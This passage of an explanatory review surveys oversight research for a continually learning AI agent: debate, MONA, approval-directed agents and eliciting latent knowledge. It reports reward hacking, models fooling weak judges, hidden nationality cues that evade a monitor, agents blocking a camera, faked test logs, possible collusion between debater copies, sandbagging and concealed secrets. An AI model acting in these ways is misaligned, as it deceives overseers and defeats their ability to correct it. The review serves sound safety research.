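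Language-model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation. It tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with the stronger model proposing and criticizing answers and the weaker one judging. Debate helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism without checking it. A single critique helped about as much as a longer exchange.

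Those experiments used debate to help a judge but did not train the debaters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train them in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which makes their work the closest to the solar-cell agent's situation. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve mathematics problems and based its reward on the verdicts of a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. This judge stayed fixed throughout and never saw the correct answers. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. In the debate version, the solver's model also played a critic, which earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost.

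With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward. More importantly, it stayed near its peak as training continued, while accuracy without the critic declined. But Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, it learned to write at great length and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. They think fooling the judge is "probably the default result from training with debate" unless developers restrict the players.

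### When nobody can find the flaw

A dishonest debater can also defeat a judge by breaking an easy question into many difficult claims, one of which is false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the false claim, and the dishonest debater may not know where it is either. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose in earlier experiments without anyone intending it.

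*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to deal with this problem. Alice, the prover, still breaks the question into claims, but Bob, the estimator, now gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If Alice has hidden the flaw so well that she can't find it herself, she can't reliably show that any of Bob's probabilities is wrong, so he can give the whole argument a low probability and win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can do this with about as much computation as Alice uses.

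The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some true arguments. Alice needs a stable argument, one in which small changes in the probabilities of the claims don't much change the probability of the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 20 independent claims are all true. If each claim has a 99% chance of being true, the conclusion has an 82% chance. If Bob lowers each claim to 95%, the conclusion falls to 36%. The conclusion's probability would hardly change if it needed only any 12 of the 20 claims. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, caused by how that version defined stability.

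### Overseeing a stronger system

Even a good set of rules works less well as the gap between judge and debaters grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* using Elo ratings, which are used in chess to turn differences in strength into odds. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight. From these, they estimated how often overseers would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability, a gap at which the weaker player in chess would expect to score about 9%.

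| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw that the stronger model planted in a program | 10.0% |
| A role-played attempt by an AI to escape from its company | 9.4% |

The estimates already allow for working in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Working in stages helps only up to a point, because every stage has to succeed. If each of ten stages works 95% of the time, all ten would work only about 60% of the time.

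Debate did best partly because stronger judges were better at judging, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judge. Engels and colleagues caution that their set-up assumes the debaters really oppose each other, and that advanced agents might cooperate to deceive the judge. The solar-cell agent would also get further ahead of a judge that wasn't learning with every week of work.

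### Six months of building a company

Byrnes thinks such methods fit poorly with an agent that keeps learning. His example in *Foom & Doom 2* is an AI that has spent six months working out a strategy and organization for a new company. The usual plan for supervising it is to have a weaker, trusted AI check a small sample of its decisions, spending much longer on each than the stronger AI did.

At 50 decisions a day, the AI would have made about 9,000, and a 0.1% sample would contain nine. One might be to turn down the cheapest supplier. The reasons could include a phone call in the second month, a failed trial in the fourth, and a sense of which customers will put up with delays. A supervisor that looks at the decision alone can't tell whether it was wise, foolish or corrupt. Byrnes concludes that checking 0.1% of the decisions is hardly easier than checking all of them by redoing the whole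 project.

The supervisor could try to learn what the stronger AI has learned, but Byrnes thinks this could corrupt the supervisor. If new discoveries can change the stronger AI's motives, they could also change the supervisor's, so he would trust the supervisor less the longer it supervised.

He also doubts that there would be a suitable supervisor. He considers language models basically trustworthy but not competent enough to make much difference, and he doesn't know how to make even a weak brain-like AI trustworthy. In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that the change would be more gradual. He expects a worse version of such an AI to come before a full AGI, probably with language models as components, and many current safety techniques to carry over. That would give developers a weaker agent to experiment on, though not necessarily one they could trust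 to supervise.

### Which copy should argue?

Debate can help with the missing knowledge because the critic doesn't have to be weaker than the agent. If the company copies its AI the evening before a review, the copy also remembers the phone call and the failed trial. The copy can say that the supplier was late only once in six deliveries, and the judge can look that up. The two sides can argue about the evidence as well as the decision, until they reach a claim that someone with no knowledge of the company can check.

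This answers a good part of Byrnes's example, but only if the copy is recent. Irving and colleagues want debaters of equal strength, since a stronger one could tell lies that the other couldn't refute, so they use the same weights for both. Two copies of the solar-cell agent would start to become unequal as soon as they had different experiences. A copy from the first year wouldn't understand the processes the agent invented in the third. A copy that had spent all three years as a full-time critic would know a great deal about the judges and much less about furnaces.

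The laboratory would therefore have to make a new copy of the agent to act as critic in each debate. Kenton and colleagues trained a single set of weights on both the solver's and the critic's rewards. To train the agent in both roles, the laboratory would need to merge each copy's experience back into the original, or have the original play the critic on some days. Otherwise, deleting each copy would also delete whatever it had learned about finding faults.

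Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activity, which should make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not always easy to refute. A fresh copy could also read that activity more easily than an outsider could, because two copies made the night before would have the same concepts in the same places. After months apart, their newer concepts might no longer match.

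But the copy inherits the original's desires along with its knowledge. If both want a hidden stock of furnace time, or a secret copy outside the laboratory, the critic may prefer not to expose a plan to get it. Suppose exposing the plan would win the debate and earn the critic 1 point, while staying silent would earn no points. If the critic thinks the plan has a 10% chance of success and values success at 20 points, staying silent has an expected value of 2 points, more than it would get from winning the debate.

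Irving and colleagues argue that repeating a zero-sum debate gives the debaters no reason to cooperate. This holds as long as the debaters care only about the debate. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that it could fail if one debater took over the computer running the game and let both sides win forever. The other debater could win by exposing the attempt, but it would have to prefer winning that one debate to winning all the later ones. A language model that exists only for one conversation has less to gain from such a bargain than an agent with long-term plans.

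Even an imperfect critic could change the agent's incentives. Under the scoring used earlier, a successful lie earns 1 point and a detected one loses 10, so a lie with a 5% risk of detection is worth 0.45 points on average. If the critic raises the risk to 15%, the average falls to −0.65. The agent would still have reason to tell lies that its copy was likely to miss or keep quiet about.

Working in the physical world creates other difficulties. The solar-cell agent runs the test bench, so it might be able to fake the readings that a debate relied on. The staff would need instruments that neither debater could tamper with. Irving and colleagues also say that an AI that acts in the world needs a debate for every action, although a model of the judge could decide most of them. They expect to stop holding debates once training ends, so debates would have to continue indefinitely for an agent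 that never stops learning.

### Who should judge?

The obvious candidate for a trusted judge is a language model, backed up by people. Language models have become far more capable since June 2025, when Byrnes gave his low opinion of their competence, so that part of his objection is weaker. However, he thinks the reinforcement learning behind much of the recent improvement also makes models more willing to lie and cheat. If so, the laboratory might have to choose between a judge that is too weak and one that it trusts less.

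A language model with fixed weights would at least not be corrupted in the way Byrnes fears. The laboratory could restart it for each debate and give it only the notes it needed. The judge in Kenton's experiment stayed the same throughout and was still useful after the solver surpassed it. But the solver was improving at a familiar kind of mathematics problem, whereas the solar-cell agent might develop concepts that no judge had seen.

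Researchers disagree about how much a judge could learn from notes. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes imagines giving a language model a textbook on a science unlike anything in its training. He thinks the model could not understand, criticize and extend the field. The judge in a debate has an easier job, since it needs to decide only one narrow point. Irving and colleagues think it might sometimes do so without knowing what the words mean, as a person who has never heard of a "left adjoint" can check whether one statement about left adjoints follows from three others. They admit that this will make readers uneasy, and that a debater might get such a judge to accept a flawed step.

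Language-model judges seem promising for the company. A company doesn't usually develop a new science in six months, and the case for or against a supplier might fit on a few pages. The agent's "sense of which customers will put up with delays" is harder to judge, because it may come from thousands of small impressions that nobody recorded. Under the prover-estimator rules, the critic could give a claim based on it a low probability, and the judge would then reject any decision that depended on that claim, even a good one. A company that accepted only decisions its AI could defend in this way would be safer, but would lose some of the benefit of the AI's six months of experience.

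### Imitating somebody who is still learning

Each round of amplification produces a model that learns by imitation. The solar-cell agent doesn't learn that way, so the laboratory couldn't amplify the agent itself and could use amplification only to build a separate system to oversee or replace it.

Byrnes doubts that such a system could be powerful enough. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), he keeps Christiano's idea of an agent that acts only as its supervisor would approve, but rejects amplification as a way to build one. He expects systems built by amplification to matter about as much as internet search engines do. His main reason is the same one he gives for doubting that language models can acquire the ability to learn on the job through imitation. A thousand models imitating chemists could split up a question that chemists already know how to divide.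 But if the answer required a concept that no chemist had yet formed, one of the models would have to spend months developing it without any change to its weights.

Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could search through every possible program until it found one that learned exactly as the person it was imitating did. Researchers sometimes search for better learning algorithms automatically, but Byrnes says that even ambitious searches choose among options that take only about 100 bits to specify. The code for a complete learning algorithm contains far more information.

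One critic replied that developers could train a system to imitate human learning too. The system would update itself as it worked, and training would adjust those updates until it learned the way people do. Byrnes agreed that this was possible in principle if developers already had a family of learning algorithms that included the human one. But he questioned why they would then need amplification, since they could imitate one good researcher, run a million copies at 100 times human speed, and have them work on AI safety.

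The critic answered that nobody knows how a person would think after 1,000 years, so there would be nothing to imitate. Plain copies might also be much less capable than other AIs that cost the same to run, and people would eventually want a more capable system. These are fair reasons to want amplification even if imitation improves. But the critic also agreed that learning within a context window, with the weights fixed, is probably not enough. Amplification would therefore need a new kind of imitator to keep up with the solar-cell agent, whereas the laboratory could try debate using existing language models.

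## Training on approval instead of outcomes

Christiano developed iterated amplification partly as a way to build the approval-directed agents he had described in 2014. Most agents choose the action they expect to lead to the best result. In *Approval directed agents*, an AI called Arthur instead estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each action if he thought about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. When Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves Hugh would think are good, even if other moves would be more likely to win.

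Hugh rarely has to rate anything himself, because Arthur predicts how he would rate each action if he had hours to think, powerful computers and assistants to consult. The ratings can also cover very small decisions, such as which line of play to examine next in a chess game, so the whole system could become much better at chess than Hugh is. Christiano expects mistakes in the set-up to do little harm, because if Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will work carelessly rather than skilfully pursue the wrong goal.

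Hugh still has to choose his rating scale carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rates crossing a bridge that collapses −100 and an unnecessary detour 0.9, the expected rating for crossing falls to about zero and Arthur takes the detour.

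### Approval later and approval now

An agent can seek a person's future approval or choose plans that the person would approve of now, and only the second approach discourages deception. Suppose the solar-cell agent has a failed batch and could alter the test log to show a record result. If it seeks the manager's future approval, it predicts how she will react when she reads the log on Friday. She would rate the false result 9 out of 10 and an honest report 4, so the agent alters the log. If it judges plans by what she would think of them now, it predicts how she would rate the whole plan today, including the altered log. She would rate that plan 0, so the agent reports the failure.

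*Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, compares this second method with an earlier solution to wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its reward circuit to maximize the circuit's output. Agents that judge plans by their current goals avoid this, because tampering does nothing for those goals. But an agent whose goal is to please a person can still manipulate that person, which Demski calls the hard problem of wireheading. Judging plans by the person's current opinion is a similar solution, since somebody who hasn't been brainwashed would object to a plan to brainwash them.

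Demski saw two difficulties. The agent needs a learned model of the person's judgement, and that model may be wrong. The agent also has to compete with other agents that are free to plan ahead.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned approval into a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits each step only with its own reward, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer must make that estimate without seeing what the step leads to.

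MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, such as disabling a sensor now to cheat later. The agent's reward for the first step doesn't include anything gained from the later cheating, so training gives it no reason to prepare for that cheating, even if the overseer would never have noticed. MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step.

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that passed them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the team told it to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

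Under ordinary training, Gemini learned to write tests that were easy to pass. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then a program that returned the list unchanged. When trained with MONA on the same scores, it wrote a program that sorted the list. The MONA version earned less reward than the ordinary version but did better on held-out tests.

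In the second experiment, Gemini summarized a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers had invented the data so that the right answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Comparing income with expenses gave the right answer 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any hint of nationality in the summary.

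The ordinary version was soon almost always right. It had learned to describe English applicants' finances in a more negative tone, which the monitor did not detect. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report in their post *MONA* that the MONA version stayed at about 70%.

The third experiment was a game on a grid of 16 squares. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and the game ended when a camera saw a box go in. The designers wanted one box in the hole, but an agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Agents trained to look many steps ahead did this. An agent trained with MONA, using approval based on an ideal player, pushed in only one. Retraining with MONA also corrected an agent that had started out always cheating, so MONA can undo cheating as well as prevent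 it.

Training on approval stops working if the approval depends on results. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and based approval on whether the copy's decision was successful. The summaries began to convey nationality again. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders might spot the hidden hint and correctly predict a high reward.

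### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA doesn't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognize. The standard example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible strategy if the approval perfectly reflects future reward. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each point onward, MONA does at least as well as imitating that expert.

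Real overseers are less reliable. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* repeated the grid game with a learned model as the overseer. In small pilot runs, the best calibrated version never cheated, but mainly because the agent failed to learn the task. It did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% when the approval was perfect.

Developers can compromise by letting the agent optimize over a few steps and relying on approval for later consequences. In the grid game, this improved performance when the approval was unreliable, but the agent cheated again when it could optimize over too many steps. The safe number of steps was higher when the agent needed more boxes to block the camera. A laboratory wouldn't know how many steps its agent needed to cheat, so it would have to guess a low number.

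### A value function built to look ahead

The solar-cell agent uses its value function to account for later rewards. In the earlier furnace example, the new film's value approached 3.7, with 1 coming from its own reward and 2.7 from the promising sample it led to. MONA sets γ, the weight on later rewards, to 0. This removes the 2.7, so the staff have to replace it with points for the film's promise. The film's value then approaches 3 if they give it 2 points, but only 1 if they see no promise in it.

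Programmers could easily make that change, so the architecture doesn't rule out MONA. But value would no longer spread back from the test bench to the choice of solvent and the habit of reading papers, so the agent would come to value those things only if the staff approved of them.

The agent's separate world model reduces this drawback somewhat, because results can still shape the agent's beliefs even though MONA limits how they shape its desires. If a solvent ruins a batch, the agent learns this and can say so in its next proposal.

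However, the staff also learn from results. Suppose the agent happens to propose recalibrating the test bench, the recalibration makes every cell look better, and the staff see only the record results that follow. They may start to approve of recalibration for its own sake. MONA gives the agent no reason to plan this, but once the staff had been fooled, MONA would reinforce the agent's habit of proposing recalibration.

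Byrnes considers the same method in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*, which he wrote before the DeepMind experiments and later updated. The older name, "process-based supervision", also covers a stricter approach described in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, in which systems divide a task into steps people can understand and their reasoning is supervised directly. Byrnes discusses a version he learned from the AI safety writer Holden Karnofsky, in which the AI may think for hours in ways nobody can follow, but only in a sealed environment. The AI then proposes a step. Auditors rate some of these proposals before anyone carries them out, and each rating trains only the thinking that led to that proposal.

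Byrnes agrees that this stops training from rewarding small, undetected grabs for power in the outside world. But he thinks a brain-like agent would probably still develop long-term desires. To please the auditors, the solar-cell agent must predict what they expect each step to achieve. The thought "this will give us cheaper cells next year" will often accompany proposals the auditors rate highly, so the value function may give it a positive weight. Wanting cheaper cells next year then helps the agent pass audits, until it finds an irreversible step that would serve this desire but that the auditors would have hated. Karnofsky thinks this kind of goal misgeneralization is possible, but less likely than problems caused by directly rewarding bad results.

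Byrnes is more worried that the AI would be less capable, because auditors would lack context, just as the new company's supervisor did. Suppose it would help an AI designing an aeroplane to ask the bolt supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel. An auditor can't tell that this question is more useful than many others that sound equally sensible, so an AI that cares only about the audit has no reason to pick it.

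The AI might also ask to buy a $225 document on laser safety because it is unsure of a rule. The auditor can't check whether it is really unsure, so training rewards requests that look informative, whether or not they would teach the AI anything. Byrnes suspects that such an AI might achieve nothing significant, though he worries that he has missed good counter-arguments.

Rohin Shah, one of MONA's developers, gave a more hopeful account of an agent that uses a computer. In his account, the overseer sees the immediate result of each action. If the overseer wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu, they can approve going back and then clicking the booking link. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. This seems right for booking a table, where mistakes show up at once, but the overseer may not find out for months whether the solar-cell agent chose a good solvent.

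### Pride in honesty

In March 2026 Byrnes tried to make Christiano's idea work for brain-like AGI without relying on amplification or short-sighted training. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* gives the example of Alex, a man who takes pride in being honest. Byrnes claims that such pride comes from greatly admiring at least one person who, Alex believes, values honesty. Byrnes calls this person Hugh. Alex would love Hugh's approval, but he doesn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. Even if the trick might impress the real Hugh later, Alex already imagines Hugh being appalled by it.

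Alex can still plan decades ahead, because the imagined Hugh judges whole plans. He also knows more about them than an auditor would. The real laboratory manager sees only the proposal the agent shows her, but an imagined manager would react to the agent's actual thought, including the part about altering the log.

Byrnes traces this pride to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward. People find it rewarding when somebody they like or admire thinks well of them, and even when they only imagine that approval, including from someone dead or fictional. If the drive works as Byrnes thinks, programmers might be able to write something like it into an AGI's reward function, with the human supervisor in Hugh's place.

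He leaves two problems open, both of them Demski's difficulties applied to a brain-like agent. The first is how to keep the imagined supervisor accurate. A person considers several plans a second, so no human could check them all, and an AGI's plans would be patterns in a world model that people can't read. So the agent needs a learned substitute for the supervisor, which may start to differ from the real one.

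The second problem is that the supervisor may not understand the AGI's ideas well enough to judge them. Byrnes imagines an AGI that wonders whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. The real supervisor has no idea what that means, so an accurate simulation of the supervisor couldn't judge the plan either. One commenter suggests rewarding the AGI for explaining new concepts until the simulated supervisor understands them. That might help, although a persuasive explanation can also be wrong.

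### Wei Dai's questions

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, asked in the comments whether people have the second problem too. Dai suggested that the cleverest people, such as John von Neumann and Terence Tao, may choose mathematics because others can check their work there, unlike in philosophy or long-term strategy. If so, people aren't proof that the problem can be solved. Byrnes answered that he meant only that imagined approval can guide a person's conduct without guiding her technical work. For example, a physicist may behave in ways she thinks Jesus would approve of and still judge string theory for herself.

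This answer works for honesty, since the manager doesn't need to understand a new process to object to faking its results. It works less well for choosing between two risky experiments, because the manager may need to understand both to judge what is responsible.

Dai also asked what would correct imagined approval if it diverged from what is good. He couldn't think of anyone in philosophy or long-term strategy whose main motive was the approval of fictional or historical people. Byrnes replied that he needs only a few cases to show that a brain can work this way. Some people act on their self-image even when they are sure nobody will find out, or sure the people they care about most will despise them for it. But this doesn't explain how to correct imagined approval when it is wrong.

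The laboratory could compare the agent's imagined manager with the real one. Christiano similarly suggests that Arthur should sometimes consult the real Hugh, even if Arthur already knows what Hugh wants. But if the manager's reactions also serve as reward, the agent is rewarded whenever she is pleased, including when it has deceived her, which would teach it to seek approval later.

### Honesty without a risk of getting caught

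Byrnes discusses this danger in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). Programmers could choose whom the AGI admires, but they would have little control over which of that person's standards it adopted. He thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because the other person's immediate reaction depends on how honest the AGI seems.

Byrnes prefers to start from something the agent enjoys for its own sake. A man who loves wine tends to admire other wine lovers, and so becomes proud of what he knows about wine. An agent that hated confusion and loved understanding might similarly come to admire people who explain things truthfully, and take pride in doing so itself. Byrnes admits that this sounds convoluted and that he is still unsure how part of the mechanism works.

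He also considers whether honesty depends on a balance of power. When he is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence might be certain that nobody could catch it, in which case it would never imagine this.

But Byrnes notices that he dreads getting caught even in lies that wouldn't bother the other person, yet hardly minds annoying people by publicly disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. He infers that he mainly fears failing his own standard. He also thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble while leading Singapore for 30 years, though he concedes that Lee never had absolute power. He concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they form in the right way.

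The earlier example of batch 212 shows why the source of the motive matters. Leaving the failed batch out of the report was worth 3 points in furnace time, and reporting it was worth 1.5. If fear of discovery is the agent's only reason for honesty, it reports the batch only when the risk of being caught is above 7.5%. If pride gives dishonesty a weight of −2, leaving the batch out is worth only 1 point even with no risk of being caught, so the agent reports it. While the staff can still catch most lies, both agents would usually file the same reports.

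## Eliciting latent knowledge

Whatever its motives, an agent that plans to alter the test log must know that the log will be false, because otherwise it couldn't predict how the staff will react. The staff might therefore try to access the agent's beliefs directly instead of relying on it to report them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem in detail. It calls knowledge latent when an AI uses it but doesn't report it.

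### A diamond, a camera and a planner

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Given a camera's recent footage and a possible sequence of actions, a learned predictor generates the video the camera would record if the AI took those actions. People rate some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to predict the ratings. A planner then searches for actions whose predicted video would be rated highly.

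Christiano and colleagues stated the problem for a machine much like the solar-cell agent, with a learned world model and a planner that uses it. They call this design "model-based RL". Most later experiments have used language models.

The planner might find a sequence of actions that is far too complicated for a person to follow and ends with a perfect picture of the diamond. The plan might stop a thief, or it might leave the diamond missing and a photograph in front of the lens. In the second case, the predictor can get the picture right only if it has somehow represented the photograph, so it already contains the information people need. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than the AI learns to fool them.

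### Two reporters with the same score

Developers could add a *reporter*, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions about it. To train it, people supply the answers in cases simple enough for them to be sure what happened, and hope the reporter will also answer harder questions honestly.

Two quite different reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words. The *human simulator* looks only at the actions and the predicted video and works out what a person would conclude from them. Suppose the question is whether the diamond is still in the vault:

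| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| *Training:* nobody breaks in | Yes | Yes |
| *Training:* a thief carries the diamond out in full view | No | No |
| *Training:* a thief clumsily tapes a photograph over the lens, then takes the diamond | No | No |
| *Later:* a plan nobody can follow replaces the camera's picture, and the diamond is gone | No | Yes |
| *Later:* an odd reflection hides a diamond that is still there | Yes | No |

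On 1,000 training cases like the first three, both reporters match every label. If people mislabel ten of the cases, the human simulator still matches all 1,000 labels but the direct translator matches only 990, so training favours the wrong reporter.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved general versions of both points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every agent that maximises reward in all circumstances ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training based only on behaviour may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. The second theorem doesn't establish how likely that is, and it doesn't rule out training that favours one reporter over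 the other based on its internal workings.

### Two attempts to favour the translator

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for any plausible case in which it would fail. One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the labels. If the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, the operator might exploit one while the observers check three others and find nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observers would then give wrong answers in training, so training would favor the translator.

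The breaker replies with a better simulator, which reasons as a very thorough person would, checks all hundred weaknesses, and catches everything the operator tries. Later the AI exploits a fact about transistors that nobody knows, and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Debate or amplification could teach people more about transistors. But even if those methods work perfectly, the breaker can argue that explaining everything the predictor has learned might take far more computing than training the predictor did.

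The other proposal is to penalize complicated reporters. A human simulator must contain a model of how people think, whereas a translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to ours. If the simulator takes 10 million numbers to specify, and the translator takes 100 numbers for each of 1,000 concepts, or 100,000 in all, the penalty would favour the translator. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends only on people. If the predictor represents the vault atom by atom, each entry, such as the one for "diamond", might take a million numbers. The dictionary would then need a billion, and the penalty would favour the simulator.

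A breaker needs only one conceivable case where the method fails, so neither failure shows that the method would fail in practice. At the time, Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that a solution to the worst case exists. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, then held a contest for new proposals. By the time the contest closed in 2022, it had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Four years later, Friedl and colleagues still had no solution to offer.

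### When the concepts don't match

ARC describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. The mapping would be easy if the predictor stored what is at each position in space, because the reporter could check the positions inside the vault for the diamond. If the predictor instead represented the world as atoms, the mapping would be longer, but people at least know what atoms are.

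Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy mismatches, in which the AI's patterns are neither finer nor coarser than ours and may not resemble any human concept. Suppose the staff ask the solar-cell agent whether a film is contaminated. By its third year, the agent may have replaced that concept with forty overlapping kinds of defect, some of which the staff would call contamination if they understood them. An honest reporter would have to classify each case as the staff would, although the staff have never seen most of the cases. Friedl and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their proof by assuming that people and the AI share the same variables. They ask what an honest answer would mean if nothing in the AI's model corresponded to the question.

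Optimists expect such cases to be rare, because the AI and its overseers live in the same world and the AI has to predict what people say about it. Translation might also be more natural for a reporter to learn, since the predictor has already computed the answer. Researchers can test that hope on language models.

### Probes for truth

A *probe* is a small classifier that detects a concept in a network's internal activity. Researchers can train one on statements they know to be true or false, then test it on others. According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), most studies find that language models represent truth roughly linearly, so a weighted sum of activity levels is enough to detect it.

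Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, does without most of the labels. It takes a statement and its negation and looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two, p₊ and p₋, make this quantity small:

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes the probe for always answering 0.5. The second term is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5. Truth passes this test, but so does anything else that flips when a statement is negated, including what a person would believe, so the human simulator is as consistent as the direct translator.

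*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) points out that earlier studies trained probes on one or a few datasets and tested them on similar ones, so the probes may have learned quirks of those datasets. Somebody must also decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale means "true", and Fabien Roger found in 2023 that this decision alone could make some probes with random weights look good.

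Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In addition problems, for example, the models accepted a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high. They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob, which resembles moving from cases people can check to cases where they can't trust the answer.

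The best probe, which was trained with labels for the easy questions, recovered 75% of the gap between Bob's errors and Alice's knowledge on the hard questions, and 89% when the questions were no harder than those in training. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% on the hard questions, but only 15% when the team trained it on everyone's questions at once, as its designers intended. The knowledge was still there, since a probe trained with the right answers could extract it almost as well from Bob's prompts as from Alice's.

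Based on the averages Mallen and colleagues report, recovering 75% of the gap means ranking a true answer above a false one a little under 80% of the time. That is useful to a person investigating one answer, but a planner needs much higher accuracy. Suppose it considers 10,000 plans that lose the diamond while looking good on camera, and the reporter catches 99.9% of them. Ten bad plans remain, and the planner has no reason to prefer a good plan to one of these.

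Other researchers have studied tampering itself. Mallen and colleagues describe a 2023 benchmark by Roger, Greenblatt and others in which models are trained on measurements of an outcome. It tests whether a method can recover the outcome after learning only from cases where the measurements were accurate. This is a small version of the diamond problem, though the models received no extra training to make sure they knew the truth. For reinforcement learners, *REALab* (2020) provides a simulated world in which agents can influence their own feedback, whereas most training environments are built on the assumption that they can't. It tests whether agents tamper but doesn't try to extract what they know.

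### Models that keep secrets

More recent work trains a model to hide information and then tries to extract it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of these models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One gave hints about a secret word but would not say it. Another followed an encoded instruction without revealing it, and the third used knowledge of the user's gender but denied having it. A smaller model then had to guess the secret.

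The most effective methods needed no access to the model's internals. The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, or had it write the user's side of the conversation. These methods revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, but worked much less well for the secret word, which training had strongly suppressed. Reading the model's internal activity also helped, but less, partly because a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret internally.

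The winning trick would probably not carry over to the solar-cell agent. A language model completes "My secret is:" because it learned to continue text, and its secrecy seems to be mainly a trait of the assistant character. The agent speaks when speaking seems worthwhile, so starting a sentence for it wouldn't commit it to finishing the sentence. The lesson about internal activity should carry over better. The staff would do best to read the agent's beliefs about the lamp while it is planning a measurement, because it needs those beliefs then, rather than while it is fending off questions in a meeting.

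Secrets that researchers plant in a model may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites work on censored language models, which withhold real knowledge. It also describes a study that recovered almost all the hidden ability of models that deliberately underperform, by training them on a weaker model's annotated work and then by reinforcement learning with the weaker model as judge. This method recovers skill at tasks that a weaker model can judge, but the owners in the vault example need the answer to a question that nobody except the AI can check.

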